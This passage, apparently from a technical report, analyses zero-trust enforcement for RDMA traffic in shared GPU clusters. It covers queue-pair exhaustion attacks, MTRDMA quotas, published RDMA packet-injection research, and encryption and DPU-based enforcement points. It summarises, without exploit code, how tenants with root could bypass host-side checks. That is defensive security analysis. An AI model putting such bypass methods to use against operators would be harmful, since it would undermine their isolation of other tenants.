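None of these kernel controls can set different queue-pair limits for different tenants. This matters when tenants share a network card, because the card keeps the state of active queue pairs in a small on-chip memory, about 2 MB on the ConnectX-6 cards that Wang and colleagues tested. One tenant can fill that memory and push out other tenants' entries.

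Wang and colleagues reproduced the effect with two servers on a 100 Gb/s RoCE link. A victim with four queue pairs was sending at 91.5 Gb/s when a noisy neighbour opened 100 queue pairs and sent small messages over them. The victim's rate fell to 63 Gb/s and then to 3.3 Gb/s, a loss of 96.4 per cent. The link was carrying only about 38 Gb/s in total. The card was spending its time fetching the victim's connection state back from the host's memory.

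To create a queue pair, a program calls the libibverbs library, which makes a system call, and the driver then commits the new state to the network card. Software cannot evict that state afterwards, so MTRDMA, the solution Wang and colleagues propose, has to run its check before the commit. They also require the check to work with unmodified applications, leave the kernel, drivers and firmware unchanged, run on ordinary network cards, and stay off the data path.

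Data traffic schedulers fail because they act too late. Justitia and PeRF, for example, divide bandwidth among queue pairs that already exist. In tests, the victim still lost 87.3 per cent of its bandwidth under Justitia and 88.4 per cent under PeRF.

The stock kernel is well placed to enforce limits, but its checks are too coarse. The control group does not distinguish queue pairs from other objects, and the security hooks do not authorise the creation of individual objects. A finer check would require a modified kernel, which many operators would have to validate at length. Special hardware can provide the finer check. Wang and colleagues credit Harmonic, a monitor built on a reprogrammable chip, with rejecting excess queue pairs in time, but they exclude it because most operators have not bought such hardware.

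That leaves software outside the kernel. A separate daemon could approve each request, but a round trip to it took 20 to 35 microseconds, compared with about 0.13 microseconds for a check inside the process. A shared daemon would also handle all tenants' requests one after another. Wang and colleagues therefore put the check in the tenant's own process, at the libibverbs boundary.

The case against the daemon is the weakest part of this argument, at least for a training cluster. Creating a queue pair already takes about 240 microseconds, so the daemon would add 8 to 15 per cent. MTRDMA itself added about 36 microseconds in the same kind of measurement, although the spread of 24 to 29 microseconds makes that figure uncertain. If each of the training job's 512 processes connected to the other 511, an extra 35 microseconds per queue pair would add about 18 milliseconds per process. If one daemon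 served a node's eight processes in turn, the total delay would be about 143 milliseconds in a job that runs for days.

Wang and colleagues' argument is stronger for a host with hundreds of small tenants, where requests arrive in bursts and a failed daemon would block everyone. For an operator who mainly wants security, a privileged supervisor that intercepts system calls seems worth the delay, because it would be much harder for a tenant to bypass than a library in the tenant's own memory.

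### How well MTRDMA contains a tenant

MTRDMA loads a thin layer in front of libibverbs that compares each request with the tenant's quota and forwards or rejects it. In zero-trust terms, this layer is the enforcement point, and an operator-controlled daemon acts as the policy administrator. The daemon identifies each process's tenant from credentials that the kernel supplies and publishes the quotas in memory that tenants can read but not change. If the daemon stops, enrolled processes continue under the last known quotas, but new ones cannot enrol.

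In a second run of the queue-pair test, the victim's bandwidth fell from 91.52 to 5.00 Gb/s without protection, a loss of 94.5 per cent. With MTRDMA it fell only to 91.45 Gb/s, a loss of 0.08 per cent. A neighbour that registered 16,384 small memory regions cut a victim's bandwidth by 76.3 per cent without quotas and by 0.1 per cent with them. When there was no attack, bandwidth under MTRDMA stayed within 1 per cent of normal at every message size, as expected, because the data does not pass through the check.

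The quotas have to be small, however. In a further test on a BlueField-3, a newer card, the victim still lost 13.8 per cent when its neighbour had a quota of eight queue pairs, and only a quota of four removed the loss. For ConnectX-6, Wang and colleagues advise keeping the total for all tenants below a threshold of 50 to 100 queue pairs per port, but a fully connected 512-process job would need 511 on each card. Such quotas suit cards shared by many small tenants, whereas the training job has its nodes to itself and shares its cards with no other tenant.

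A tenant can also bypass the library, since the check runs with the tenant's own privileges. MTRDMA has further layers to limit this. A guard on the device file stops processes that never enrolled, and in the test such a process created none of the 100 queue pairs it requested. An enrolled process that called the original functions directly created all 100 when no other limit applied, but only nine when the kernel's control group was set to 20 objects. The daemon also compares its records with the kernel's, and in 45 trials it corrected every mismatch within 1.06 seconds.

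The control group is a weaker safeguard than those numbers suggest. Under the same cap of 20 objects, a tenant running HERD, a key-value store that needs 1,000 memory regions, could register only 13. Raising the cap to fit HERD leaves room for 100 queue pairs, enough to repeat the original attack. So for a tenant with large but ordinary needs, the 0.08 per cent figure holds only if the tenant uses the library honestly. The daemon would detect the evasion but could not take back the queue pairs.

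MTRDMA does not revoke resources it has already granted, even from honest tenants. When an administrator lowered a quota from six queue pairs to five, all six kept working and only new requests failed. An operator has to terminate the process to end the connections, much as with a Slurm job. Wang and colleagues describe MTRDMA as a way to contain resource use and do not claim it is a security boundary. Its quotas limit how many queue pairs a tenant has, regardless of whose memory they connect to.

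### When the tenant has root

All of this assumes that the operator controls the node's kernel. In a virtual machine, the tenant runs its own kernel, and the host often passes a physical or virtual network card through to it for full network speed. The tenant's kernel then sends setup commands directly to the card. Wang and colleagues exclude this case because the commands never pass through host software, where they could be checked. The host keeps one crude control over a virtual card created with SR-IOV, a setting documented by NVIDIA that turns RoCE off for that card. Using it removes RDMA altogether and would make the node useless for the training job.

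A bare-metal tenant rents the whole machine, with root access and no host system underneath. The tenant can unload the packet filter, open any device, raise the control group's limits, disable SELinux and start programs without the library. Root can also turn RoCE back on with a single write to a settings file. A tenant can remove controls without malice, since reinstalling the operating system to get a newer driver also removes the operator's agent.

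A tenant with root can also forge an agent's reports, so a normal report proves little. The provider does learn something useful if the reports stop. The provider has to respond from outside the node, for example by cutting off its network port.

Whether a host agent counts as an enforcement point therefore depends on who the subject is. A company that rents 64 bare-metal nodes can use agents and kernel checks to restrict its own researchers if those researchers don't have root. *Attestation is All You Need* presents AEGIS, a design for that kind of setting that links monitoring on each node to containment through Slurm. The design assumes that the operator controls the monitor and that the adversary does not start with root.

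For the provider, the subject is the company itself, which can tamper with the same agents. The company has the same problem on any node where a researcher gains root through a kernel flaw. In both cases, the check needs to run on equipment that root on the node does not control, such as a switch or a DPU (a network card with its own processors and operating system).

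## RDMA between nodes: one check at setup, none per transfer

According to NVIDIA's security guidelines for InfiniBand, an ordinary RDMA network card validates memory keys in its own silicon, and an attacker with root access to the server cannot disable this check. Every gradient packet sent between nodes passes through such a card. Whether the card can act as an enforcement point depends on what it checks, and it checks only numbers that two programs agreed on when they connected.

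### The steps of an RDMA write

Suppose that process A on one node of the training job has gradients for process B on another. The write takes seven steps:

1. Each process creates a protection domain, which ties a set of queue pairs to a set of memory keys. A key works only on connections in its own domain.
2. B registers the buffer where the gradients should arrive. The driver records the buffer's location and permissions for the card, and B receives a 32-bit memory key.
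3. Each process creates a queue pair, and its card assigns the pair a 24-bit number.
4. The two processes exchange network addresses, queue-pair numbers and starting sequence numbers. B also sends A the buffer's address and memory key.
5. Each process tells its card to activate the queue pair with the other side's details.
6. A puts a request in its send queue, giving the location of the data, the remote address and the memory key, and alerts its card by writing to a register called a doorbell.
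7. A's card splits the data into packets and sends them. B's card checks each packet and copies the contents into the buffer.

B's processor takes no part in the write, which can finish without any notice to B's program.

The programs can exchange these details through the RDMA connection manager or over any other channel they share. The connection manager, a library with a kernel module, sends setup messages between the nodes. The open-source network card design in *RoCE BALBOA* (Heer, Ramhorst and colleagues, 2025) uses an ordinary TCP connection instead. In that case, no RDMA message marks the start of the session, so a monitor limited to RDMA traffic cannot detect the connection until data starts to flow.

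*NeVerMore* (Taranov, Rothenberger and colleagues, 2022) describes the order in which the receiving card checks a packet. The card first verifies two checksums, then searches its table of open connections for the packet's queue-pair number and routing information, which on RoCE includes the sender's IP address. If the connection exists, the card compares the packet's sequence number with its own counter. For a write, it also confirms that this connection may use the memory key to reach the requested address. An InfiniBand card also checks the packet's partition key. If any check fails, the card drops the packet.

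### What the checks prove

None of these values identifies a user or a job. NVIDIA describes InfiniBand's keys as access tokens that have no role in cryptographic operations. The checksums detect accidental damage, but anyone who builds a packet can compute them. An IP address identifies a machine at best, and the machine's administrator can change it. The queue-pair number identifies the receiving connection, and the packet has no field for the sending queue pair. The card infers the sender from the connection, because each connection is supposed to have only one other end. It cannot detect a different sender that supplies matching values.

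Zhu, Dhakal and colleagues (2025) write in *An RDMA-First Object Storage System with SmartNIC Offload* that anyone with a valid memory key and the target address can read or write that memory remotely without higher-level authentication. They consider this suitable for trusted high-performance clusters but risky in public clouds, where a leaked key or an overly large memory region could expose one tenant's data to another.

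Protection domains limit the risk from a leaked key, because a key works only on connections in its own domain. If a program puts all its connections in one domain, though, every peer can use any key it learns. A program can restrict a key further, to a single queue pair, with a feature called a memory window.

The numbers also stay valid when the policy changes. If a policy engine withdraws the project's approval at noon, B's card will still accept A's packets at 12:01, because the queue-pair number, sequence number and memory key are still correct. The card has no record of the project and no connection to the engine.

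When an InfiniBand card or switch drops a packet for a bad key, it can send a message called a trap to the fabric's management software. This is useful for monitoring, but a correct key from the wrong sender does not trigger a trap.

### ReDMArk and later developments

*ReDMArk* (Rothenberger, Taranov and colleagues, 2021) tested how well these numbers resist attack in InfiniBand-based protocols, including RoCE, and in the cards that implement them. It found the existing protections insufficient against both attackers inside the network and attackers on the machines at either end. The attacks it demonstrated included inserting packets into other parties' connections, accessing memory without authorisation and denying service.

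Taranov (2021), in *sRDMA*, a talk to RDMA developers, summarised the results as ten vulnerabilities under four attacker models, with six working attacks and eight proposed mitigations. The weaknesses that Taranov and Rothenberger listed with their published code include numbers that were too easy to predict, a single protection domain for all connections, limited means of detecting an attack, and a lack of encryption and authentication in the protocols.

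The 2021 results on how cards generate their numbers may not apply to current cards, because the method depends on the model and its firmware. The protocol itself lacks authentication, and better random numbers do not fix that. A year later, *NeVerMore* showed that the problem was more serious, because a user without administrator rights could insert packets into connections on a shared card. In a later talk, Taranov proposed several remedies, including adding the sender's queue-pair number to each packet, authenticating in the application, and detecting inserted packets with network equipment, as the Bedrock design does.

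The main change has been in optional hardware. According to Taranov's 2021 talk, IPsec for RoCE, which applies standard network encryption to RDMA packets, arrived in August 2020 on NVIDIA's ConnectX-6 Dx card. *The Computer System Trail* (2026) reports that many RDMA cards now include hardware encryption such as PSP, a Google protocol that encrypts traffic without using the host's processor. The default has not changed, and *Securing High-Performance Data Transfers* (Bångsbo, Hersi and colleagues, 2026) still describes RDMA as having no built-in encryption or authentication. An operator who buys a capable card but leaves encryption off has the same basic protocol that the ETH researchers examined.

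### The cost of a decision

There is not enough time to have a policy engine check every packet. A 400 Gb/s card that sends 4,096 bytes of data per packet handles about 12.2 million packets a second, ignoring headers, which leaves 82 nanoseconds for each. Wang and colleagues measured 20 to 35 microseconds per decision for a separate daemon. At 25 microseconds per decision, a service that handled one packet at a time would pass about 1.3 Gb/s, or about 0.3% of the card's speed.

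Adding more decision services would restore the throughput but would be impractical. Each card would need about 305 decisions in progress at any moment, and the job's 512 cards would need about 156,000. Every packet would still arrive 25 microseconds late, which is more than thirty times the 0.74-microsecond RDMA delay that Bångsbo and colleagues measured in a small test network.

MTRDMA's in-process check takes only 0.13 microseconds, but even that is too slow to run on every packet. Checking packets one at a time would limit the network card to about 250 Gb/s, and the processor would have to handle data that RDMA is meant to keep away from it.

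Deciding once per connection takes much less time. If every one of the 512 cards connects to every other, there are 130,816 pairs. At 35 microseconds each, a single service would need about 4.6 seconds to approve them all one after another. This delay is small for a job that runs for days, and several services working in parallel would shorten it. Even if the job opened ten queue pairs between each pair of cards, approving them all would take less than a minute.

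The service could also re-evaluate all 130,816 pairs every five minutes, which would keep it busy for about 1.5 per cent of the time. Without re-evaluation, a single approval covers a great deal of traffic. If a card ran at full speed all day and divided its packets evenly among 511 connections, each connection would carry about two billion packets. Frequent re-evaluation would take little compute, but plain RDMA gives the policy engine no good way to act on a changed decision.

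### Is RDMA compatible with zero trust?

Bypassing the kernel also rules out some familiar protections. *The Computer System Trail* points out that a program cannot apply the usual TLS encryption to RDMA requests, which can confine RDMA to traffic inside a cluster. One could easily conclude from this that RDMA and zero trust are incompatible.

The claim overstates NIST's requirement, which is for a recent decision per session, not per transfer. An RDMA connection has a clear starting point for that decision, because no data can move until both sides have activated their queue pairs. A design that checks the user, the job and the node at that point, and again every few minutes, would satisfy this part of NIST's model at least as well as a Slurm job that runs for weeks on one approval.

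Plain RDMA allows such a decision but does not require it. An operator can add one by controlling the exchange of connection details. Zhu and colleagues' storage system does this with a small control channel, which handles authentication and passes on the memory registration details before the bulk data moves over RDMA. They also suggest memory keys that are valid for a short time and a limited purpose. In NIST's terms, the service that hands out those keys acts as a policy administrator, and the memory key is the session credential.

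A memory key is a weak credential because it crosses the network unencrypted. *sRDMA* (Taranov, Rothenberger and colleagues, 2020) warns that an eavesdropper can easily obtain sensitive information from the traffic and alter packets in transit.

NIST's other requirements are harder for plain RDMA to meet. An enforcement point has to monitor the session, but the card's counters and error reports do not show which job sent a packet. It also has to end the session on command. A program can destroy its own queue pair, and a buffer's owner can disable its key by deregistering the memory, but a policy administrator outside the host cannot make a plain RDMA card do either. The administrator has to kill the process through Slurm or the kernel, or cut off the port. NIST also wants communication to include source authentication, which is proof of who sent the data, and RDMA's numbers do not provide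 that.

Taranov's talk explains why it works badly for an application to add the missing proof itself. In a one-sided write, the receiving card completes the transfer without the processor, so no software can reject a bad packet before it changes memory. The processor would also have to encrypt and decrypt all the data, and the application would have no protection against replay, where an attacker records a valid packet and sends it again.

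In tests by Heer and colleagues, a 16-core server processor encrypting in software reached at most about 3,600 megabytes per second, or 29 Gb/s, and only with gigabyte-sized buffers. The eight back-end cards on one node of the training job can send 3.2 Tb/s, so encrypting their traffic at the same rate would take about 110 such processors per node. The gradients would also have to leave GPU memory to reach a processor, a step that GPUDirect normally avoids.

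### Releasing a key as enforcement

Encryption in the network card can provide most of what is missing. After the policy engine approves a connection between two cards, the policy administrator creates a secret key for that connection and gives it to both cards. The sending card uses the key to encrypt each packet and add an authentication code, a short value that only a holder of the key can compute. The receiving card recomputes the code and drops any packet whose code does not match. A sender that knows the queue-pair number, the sequence number and the memory key still can't write to the buffer without the secret key. To end the session, the policy administrator tells the cards to delete the key.

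The policy engine makes one decision per connection, and the cards apply it to every packet without requesting another. This avoids the 82-nanosecond problem because encryption hardware works as a pipeline. *RoCE BALBOA* (Heer, Ramhorst and colleagues, 2026) presents the newer version of BALBOA, in which data takes 44 nanoseconds to pass through the encryption engine. The engine can accept another 64 bytes every 4 nanoseconds, before the earlier data has come out, so it delays each packet slightly but does not reduce the number of packets per second. A decision service that handles requests one at a time cannot overlap them in this way.

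Key release does not stop an authorised sender from misusing its access. If an attacker hijacks process A, A's card will encrypt the attacker's packets and B's card will accept them. The encryption key proves which card or connection sent a packet, while memory keys and protection domains still limit where the packet can write.

Whether a particular encryption scheme enforces anything depends on whether it rejects altered packets, how much traffic shares a key, and who installs it. Existing designs differ on all three:

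| Design | Where encryption runs | What one key covers | Who installs the key | Rejects altered packets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPsec for RoCE | Network card | All traffic between two addresses | The operating system's administrator | Yes |
| sRDMA | Network card with its own processors | One connection or one protection domain | The application | Yes |
| BALBOA | Reprogrammable network card | One connection | Software at both ends, during setup | No |
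| In-switch AES | Programmable switch | All RDMA traffic the switch encrypts | A program that configures the switch | No |

### sRDMA and IPsec

sRDMA, proposed in 2020, adds cryptography to RDMA's own connections. A program creates a secure queue pair and chooses whether the cards should authenticate only the headers, authenticate the whole packet, or encrypt the contents as well. The researchers built it on a Broadcom network card with eight Arm processor cores. A's host sends data to its card, which protects the packet. The card at the other end validates the packet before writing to memory.

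To protect against replays, sRDMA changes how RDMA counts packets. The sequence number has only 24 bits, and Taranov calculates that a card sending 200 million small packets a second would run through all the values in about 80 milliseconds. At the example's 12.2 million packets a second, a single connection would begin to repeat sequence numbers after 1.4 seconds. sRDMA therefore keeps 64-bit counters on both cards but transmits only the lowest 24 bits. The receiver can work out the rest because packets arrive in order.

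sRDMA adds little data. With the authentication settings in Taranov's comparison, it adds a 16-byte header (0.4 per cent of a 4,096-byte payload), while IPsec adds 32 bytes (0.8 per cent). Each connection also needs 26 bytes on the card for its key and counter. For 511 connections, that is about 13 kilobytes, which is small even compared with the 2 MB of connection memory on an older ConnectX-6. If all connections in a protection domain derive their keys from a shared key, the total falls to about 5 kilobytes.

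Speed was a bigger obstacle for the early designs. Heer and colleagues noted in 2025 that an earlier specialised protocol for secure RDMA had reached only 25 Gb/s, a sixteenth of what each card in the training job can send.

IPsec's advantage is that operators can buy it. In NVIDIA's *IPsec Full Offload*, an administrator installs keys for a pair of network addresses with ordinary Linux commands, and the card then does the encryption. The example uses AES-GCM, which encrypts and authenticates together. Taranov objects that IPsec does not recognise queue pairs, does not support native InfiniBand and leaves policy to the operating system, whereas sRDMA lets the application set a policy for each connection.

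For zero trust, the last objection is partly an argument for IPsec, because the application is the subject, and a subject that installs its own keys needs no one's approval. sRDMA as designed usefully lets two programs protect themselves from outsiders, but a policy administrator has no part in the session. With IPsec, the operating system's administrator holds the keys and can act on a policy engine's decision.

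IPsec uses one key for each pair of addresses, which matters less for the training job than for a shared machine. If two jobs share a node and its address, one key covers both, and the receiver can't tell them apart. The training job has its nodes to itself, so the key in effect identifies the job. Per-connection keys become worthwhile when an operator puts several tenants on one card.

Hardware on the market still seems to offer little between these two options. Heer and colleagues tried to compare BALBOA with the encryption hardware in NVIDIA's BlueField-3. The documented method wraps RDMA traffic in an IPsec tunnel and requires a modified version of strongSwan, an open-source IPsec program, which they could not build. They found no evidence of another supported way to encrypt individual RDMA flows on that card. Slides from the Netdev conference describe an alternative in which Marvell's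 OCTEON hardware encrypts RoCE packets with MACsec, a standard for protecting Ethernet links. MACsec keys also belong to a network link, not to an RDMA connection.

### BALBOA

When the designer controls the whole card, encryption can run at full link speed. BALBOA runs on a reprogrammable chip and works with commercial RDMA cards and switches, and its 2026 version encrypts at the full 100 Gb/s of its link. The encryption engine takes up about 5 per cent of the chip's logic, compared with 3.4 per cent for the whole RDMA implementation, and uses an estimated one-third of a watt or so.

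The training job would need four times that speed. Heer and colleagues expect the design to reach 200 Gb/s on newer chips and suggest running several copies on one chip to reach 400 Gb/s, but they haven't measured either speed. BALBOA's default limit of 500 queue pairs is also just below the 511 that a fully connected job needs on each card, although an operator can raise the limit.

The first version encrypted each 16-byte block separately in ECB mode, so identical blocks of data produced identical encrypted blocks. Long runs of zeros in a set of gradients would remain visible as a pattern. The second version uses counter mode (CTR), which hides such patterns by mixing a different value into each block. BALBOA builds that value from the queue-pair number and packet counters, which commercial cards do not expose to outside designers.

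However, counter mode does not detect changes. A forged or altered packet that passes RDMA's ordinary checks would decrypt to the wrong data, which the card would write to memory. Withholding the key therefore stops an unauthorised party from reading the gradients, but does not reliably stop them from corrupting the gradients. Corruption may be the greater concern in training, because each GPU combines the data it receives with its own results. BALBOA would need an authentication code to be a full enforcement point.

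The same card can also inspect packet contents. Heer and colleagues added a small neural network that looks for executable programs hidden in RDMA data. It detected 97.8 per cent of payloads made up entirely of executable code and 89.4 per cent of those that contained some. It checks every packet at 100 Gb/s alongside the normal packet processing and adds no measurable delay, and the card can drop a suspicious packet before it reaches memory.

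The technique would be of little use on gradients, however, because they are arrays of numbers, not files. False alarms would also be a problem, because at 12.2 million packets a second, a detector that wrongly rejected one packet in a million would disrupt the exchange about twelve times a second on every card. The technique seems better suited to traffic that could plausibly contain executable files.

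### AES in a programmable switch

Bångsbo and colleagues moved encryption entirely off the host by running AES-128 in an Intel Tofino, a programmable network switch. Their system works with any brand of network card. The sending host does not need the key, which helps keep encryption out of the subject's reach, but only at the sending end.

The Tofino has no encryption hardware, so the program replaces AES's arithmetic with lookup tables. AES-128 needs ten rounds for each 16-byte block, and the switch performs one round each time a packet passes through its pipeline. A 128-byte payload has eight blocks and takes 80 passes, while a 4,096-byte payload would take 2,560.

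The switch encrypted RDMA traffic at 0.37 Gb/s with 16-byte payloads and 1.9 Gb/s with 128-byte payloads, while keeping packet loss below 0.001 per cent. Unencrypted RDMA reached 37.2 Gb/s through the same switch. At 256 bytes, the switch lost 18 per cent of packets even at 0.03 Gb/s, and a version for 384-byte payloads did not fit on the hardware. These speeds are far too slow for a training job, although Bångsbo and colleagues consider the results viable for production. Even 1.9 Gb/s is only slightly better than the 1.3 Gb/s of a decision service that examines every packet.

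The security is also limited, because the switch encrypts in ECB mode and the design does not try to stop tampering or replay. Data travels unencrypted between the sending host and the switch. The switch can't yet decrypt, so in the tests the receiving computer held the same key and decrypted in software, which uses the processor in a transfer meant to bypass it. Intel has also been phasing out the Tofino since 2025. The experiment is useful as proof that a switch can encrypt RDMA, but the network card is the better place to do it.

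### How long a key should last and who can read it

Expiring keys limit how old an access decision can be, which NIST leaves at "sometime recently". If the policy administrator replaces every key once an hour, no connection can run for more than an hour without a new approval. One service could approve all the renewals in the same 4.6 seconds as before. This disrupts jobs less than a 24-hour time limit in Slurm, because an approved job does not have to stop and reload a checkpoint. The cards would need to briefly accept both the old and new keys so that packets already in transit do not fail.

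Short key lifetimes increase the risk that the policy administrator will be down when a job's keys expire. If that happens, all the job's connections stop together, and 512 GPUs sit idle. Slurm has the opposite weakness, because running jobs continue while its controller is down. The key lifetime has to be longer than the outages the operator expects but short enough that withdrawing approval still has an effect. A lifetime between one hour and one day seems reasonable for long training jobs, with an explicit order to delete the key in emergencies.

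Expiry works only if the subject cannot keep or replace the key. When the host's operating system installs IPsec keys, root on that host can read them. This is acceptable for a company restricting researchers who lack root, but not for a provider renting out bare-metal nodes, because the tenant controls both ends of its connections. After the provider withdrew approval, the tenant could keep its traffic flowing by reinstalling an expired key or turning off encryption on all its nodes. Other tenants' keys would still protect them, but the provider could not end the session by letting the key expire. For expiry to work here, the policy administrator has to load the keys through a part of the card that the host cannot configure.

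## DPUs and SuperNICs as enforcement points outside the host

A DPU can give the operator a part of the network card that the host cannot configure. NVIDIA's BlueField-3 combines a network engine with 16 Arm processor cores, its own memory and its own copy of Linux. Those cores control the hardware that carries the server's traffic through the card, and an operator can manage the cores over a separate cable. According to CRN Asia's *Nvidia reveals BlueField-4 DPU, packed with 64-Core Grace CPU*, BlueField-3 became generally available in 2023, with 400 Gb/s of throughput.

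This makes a DPU a candidate enforcement point on bare metal, where a tenant has root and can remove any host agent. Whether it works depends on the card's mode and which of the node's networks the card serves.

### What zero-trust mode changes

NVIDIA's *Modes of Operation* describes three modes. In NIC mode, BlueField-3's Arm cores are inactive and the host controls the card like any other network adapter. In DPU mode, the Arm cores control the network hardware and expose only selected interfaces to the host. Zero-trust mode, also called restricted mode, is DPU mode that also blocks the host's remaining management access.

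DPU mode alone does not stop a tenant with root on the host from removing the enforcement point. By default, root can order a switch from DPU mode to NIC mode with a single command. Haryachyy (2026), in *Packet Filtering with VPP on BlueField-3 Arm Cores and 100G NICs*, found that the new mode takes effect only after someone cuts power to the whole server; a warm reboot is not enough. The change could therefore stay pending, unnoticed, until the next maintenance. An administrator can check for a pending change because the card's configuration tool lists the setting for the next boot beside the current one.

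In restricted mode, the host cannot make that switch. An administrator can also stop the host from loading new firmware, taking ownership of the port, reading hardware counters, using the card's tracer, or using RShim, the interface through which a host normally reaches the DPU's console. These restrictions are separate settings, so an operator should check each one. The card still looks like an ordinary network card to the tenant's programs, and RDMA works as usual.

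When the card starts, it blocks the host's network access until a virtual switch on the Arm cores has loaded its first rules, so a reboot doesn't give a tenant a period of unguarded network access.

### From a policy to a rule in hardware

NVIDIA's DOCA Platform Framework (DPF) manages large numbers of DPUs through Kubernetes. NVIDIA's *RDG for DPF Zero Trust (DPF-ZT) with VPC OVN DPU service* (2025), a reference deployment guide, uses it to divide four servers between two tenants, "red" and "blue". Each server has one BlueField-3. A policy for the red tenant reaches its packets in six steps:

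1. An administrator describes the policy in Kubernetes objects, which create a private network for the red tenant, give it a range of addresses and attach one interface on each red server.
2. A controller in the management cluster passes the policy to Open Virtual Network (OVN), open-source software for virtual networks.
3. OVN's central service translates the policy into forwarding rules.
4. An OVN agent on each DPU reads the rules it needs and configures Open vSwitch, a software switch on the Arm cores.
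5. The first packet of a new flow goes to the software switch. If the rules allow the flow, the switch loads a matching rule into the card's embedded hardware switch.
6. Later packets in the flow match that rule in hardware and bypass the Arm cores.

OVN and its controller are the policy administrator here, and the two switches on the card are the enforcement point. The guide has no real policy engine, because a person decides which servers are red and labels them by hand. An operator would have to connect the system to a scheduler or provisioning service to automate that decision.

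The last two steps avoid the limit of 82 nanoseconds per packet on a 400 Gb/s card because software decides only once per flow. Loading a rule is much slower and could take up to about 305 microseconds on the older BlueField-2, but even at that speed a card in the training job could load rules for its 511 peers in 0.16 seconds.

The administrator can revoke access through the same path. When the administrator detaches a server from the red network, OVN updates the software switch, which removes the hardware rules that no longer fit the policy. The guide's settings also make Open vSwitch recheck its installed rules at least every five seconds and discard a rule after 20 seconds without traffic. Once a rule is gone, an RDMA connection that relied on it should run out of retries and fail. With plain RDMA, an administrator outside the host could end a connection only by cutting off the whole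 port.

### What a rule can identify

A rule matches a packet's headers and the interface the packet came from. In a test on BlueField-2, NVIDIA installed rules that matched source address, destination address, protocol and port, and the hardware applied them without using the Arm cores. Rules can also separate virtual networks. NVIDIA's *DOCA SDK Documentation* describes Host-Based Networking (HBN), a service that runs a router on the DPU, copies its routing tables into hardware and can give each tenant an isolated network on top of the shared one. Developers can also use NVIDIA's DOCA Flow programming library to turn the DPU into a firewall that tracks connections.

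The interface is the most reliable of these labels. A tenant with root can write any source address into a packet, but the packet still leaves through an interface that the DPU assigned.

All RoCEv2 traffic shares one UDP port, so a rule on that port can separate RDMA from other traffic but can't distinguish one RDMA connection from another. The embedded switch can apply this rule because it sits between the card's RDMA engine and the cable, whereas a packet filter in the host's kernel can't.

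Packet headers don't identify the user or process that sent a packet, so the card can't distinguish between two researchers whose programs share an interface. When a job has its nodes to itself, the scheduler can help link traffic to a user. Slurm's controller already records which 64 nodes belong to the training job, and a script on the controller's machine could attach those nodes to a private network before the job starts and detach them afterwards. The node would then identify the job, and the job's record in Slurm would identify the user. On shared nodes, an operator could give each container its own virtual card and write separate rules for each one.

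### Reading the host's memory with DOCA Argus

The DPU can also look for the process itself by reading the list of running processes directly from the host's memory. DOCA Argus, NVIDIA's service for this, detects which Linux kernel the host runs, uses a map of that kernel to find the right structures, and reads them without an agent on the host.

NVIDIA's *RDG for DPF Zero Trust (DPF-ZT) with HBN and Argus DPU Services* (2026) gives an example in which an administrator runs the Linux command "sleep 100" on a server. Argus's log on the DPU then lists the process ID, the full command, the user and group IDs, the network namespace and a hash of the program file. An operator could use the user ID and Slurm's records to trace the process to an account and a job.

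Argus detects activity but is not in the packet path. Something else has to turn its findings into a firewall rule, and the traffic may have left by then. Argus's alerts also need tuning. In the example, the log labels "sleep", a standard Linux utility, a "foreign binary", so blocking every foreign binary would soon block ordinary work.

A tenant with root on the host may also be able to evade Argus. The guide has the administrator change the server's boot settings and reboot it before the test, although NVIDIA describes Argus as needing no configuration or active participation from the host. Those settings control the IOMMU, the hardware that limits which memory a device may read. A tenant with root can edit them, and could presumably use them to stop Argus from reading the host's memory. The tenant could also falsify the kernel's process list, and Argus would then read the false version.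 Argus therefore seems most useful to a company that monitors its own researchers, and less useful to a provider whose tenants run their own kernels.

### The unguarded back end

Everything so far concerns the network the DPU is attached to, usually the front end. According to NVIDIA, cloud providers already use BlueField DPUs to isolate tenants there. Gradients travel over the back end through SuperNICs, and host software has traditionally configured both the SuperNICs and the fabric.

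The products reflect this division. BlueField-3 SuperNICs ship in NIC mode. The GPU cluster management product described in Armada's *DOCA Catalog* runs HBN on the DPU but configures SuperNICs through a host daemon that controls RoCE, congestion control and routing. A bare-metal tenant with root could replace that daemon and change the same settings, even if the DPU protects the front end well.

An operator could close this gap by putting every BlueField-3 SuperNIC into restricted mode, since NVIDIA documents how to change the mode. But NVIDIA also credits NIC mode with lower power use and better network performance. The change would also add 512 small computers to the training job, each with an operating system to patch. ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA BlueField-4 DPU at Hot Chips 2026* (2026), a report from a chip conference, repeats NVIDIA's estimate that a separate processor for each card uses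 four times as much power as one shared DPU. NVIDIA sells the shared DPU, but the extra processors, memory and management links on every card could plausibly draw significant power in total.

### BlueField Astra

BlueField Astra, which NVIDIA announced in January 2026, uses a single DPU to control all the network cards in a server. It is part of Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack of 72 GPUs in which each server is a "compute tray". Dedicated links connect the tray's BlueField-4 DPU to each of its ConnectX-9 SuperNICs. The operator sends policies to the DPU through its management port, and the DPU programs and monitors the SuperNICs without involving the host. The tenant can use the SuperNICs to move data but cannot configure them.

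BlueField-4 installs the policies for back-end traffic and the ConnectX-9 SuperNIC enforces them in the data path, according to a later NVIDIA post, so gradients do not pass through the DPU. The DPU's 800 Gb/s network connection could not carry the full back-end traffic, since each tray has four back-end paths of 1.6 Tb/s, or 6.4 Tb/s in total. NVIDIA's statement, reported by ServeTheHome, that the DPU "owns the data path" must therefore mean that it controls the rules. In NIST's terms, the DPU is part of the policy administrator for the back end, and the SuperNIC is the enforcement point.

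The four questions show what this changes for the gradient exchange:

| Question | SuperNIC that the host configures | SuperNIC under Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Does all the traffic pass it? | Yes, for traffic between nodes on the back end | The same |
| Can it tell which subject sent the traffic? | Only by an address that root on the host can change | By node and virtual network, but not by process |
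| Can the administrator change or end the session? | Only through software on the host | Yes, by changing the SuperNIC's rules from the DPU |
| Is it out of the subject's reach? | No, if the subject has root | Yes, unless the subject breaks into the DPU or its management system |

Astra makes the most difference to the last two. A provider could revoke a tenant's back-end access while the tenant's kernel was running, and the tenant would have no setting that could undo this. In a synchronous training job, cutting off one tray would stall the exchange for all the others, so the provider would not need to reach every tray. The remaining trays could still send each other data until the provider changed their rules too.

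The answer on identity is good enough for the example job, which doesn't share its nodes. On a shared node, that answer again depends on separate virtual cards or on Argus. The first answer also doesn't cover the links between GPUs that bypass network cards. In this design, those links join all 72 GPUs in the rack.

Astra might also solve the problem of tenants who keep expired encryption keys. NVIDIA says Astra synchronises keys across the two networks, so the DPU might be able to load and delete them without involving the host. Neither of NVIDIA's two posts on Astra describes the encryption scheme or key lifetimes, so it isn't clear that operators can do this today. Both deployment guides turn off full IPsec offload on BlueField-3.

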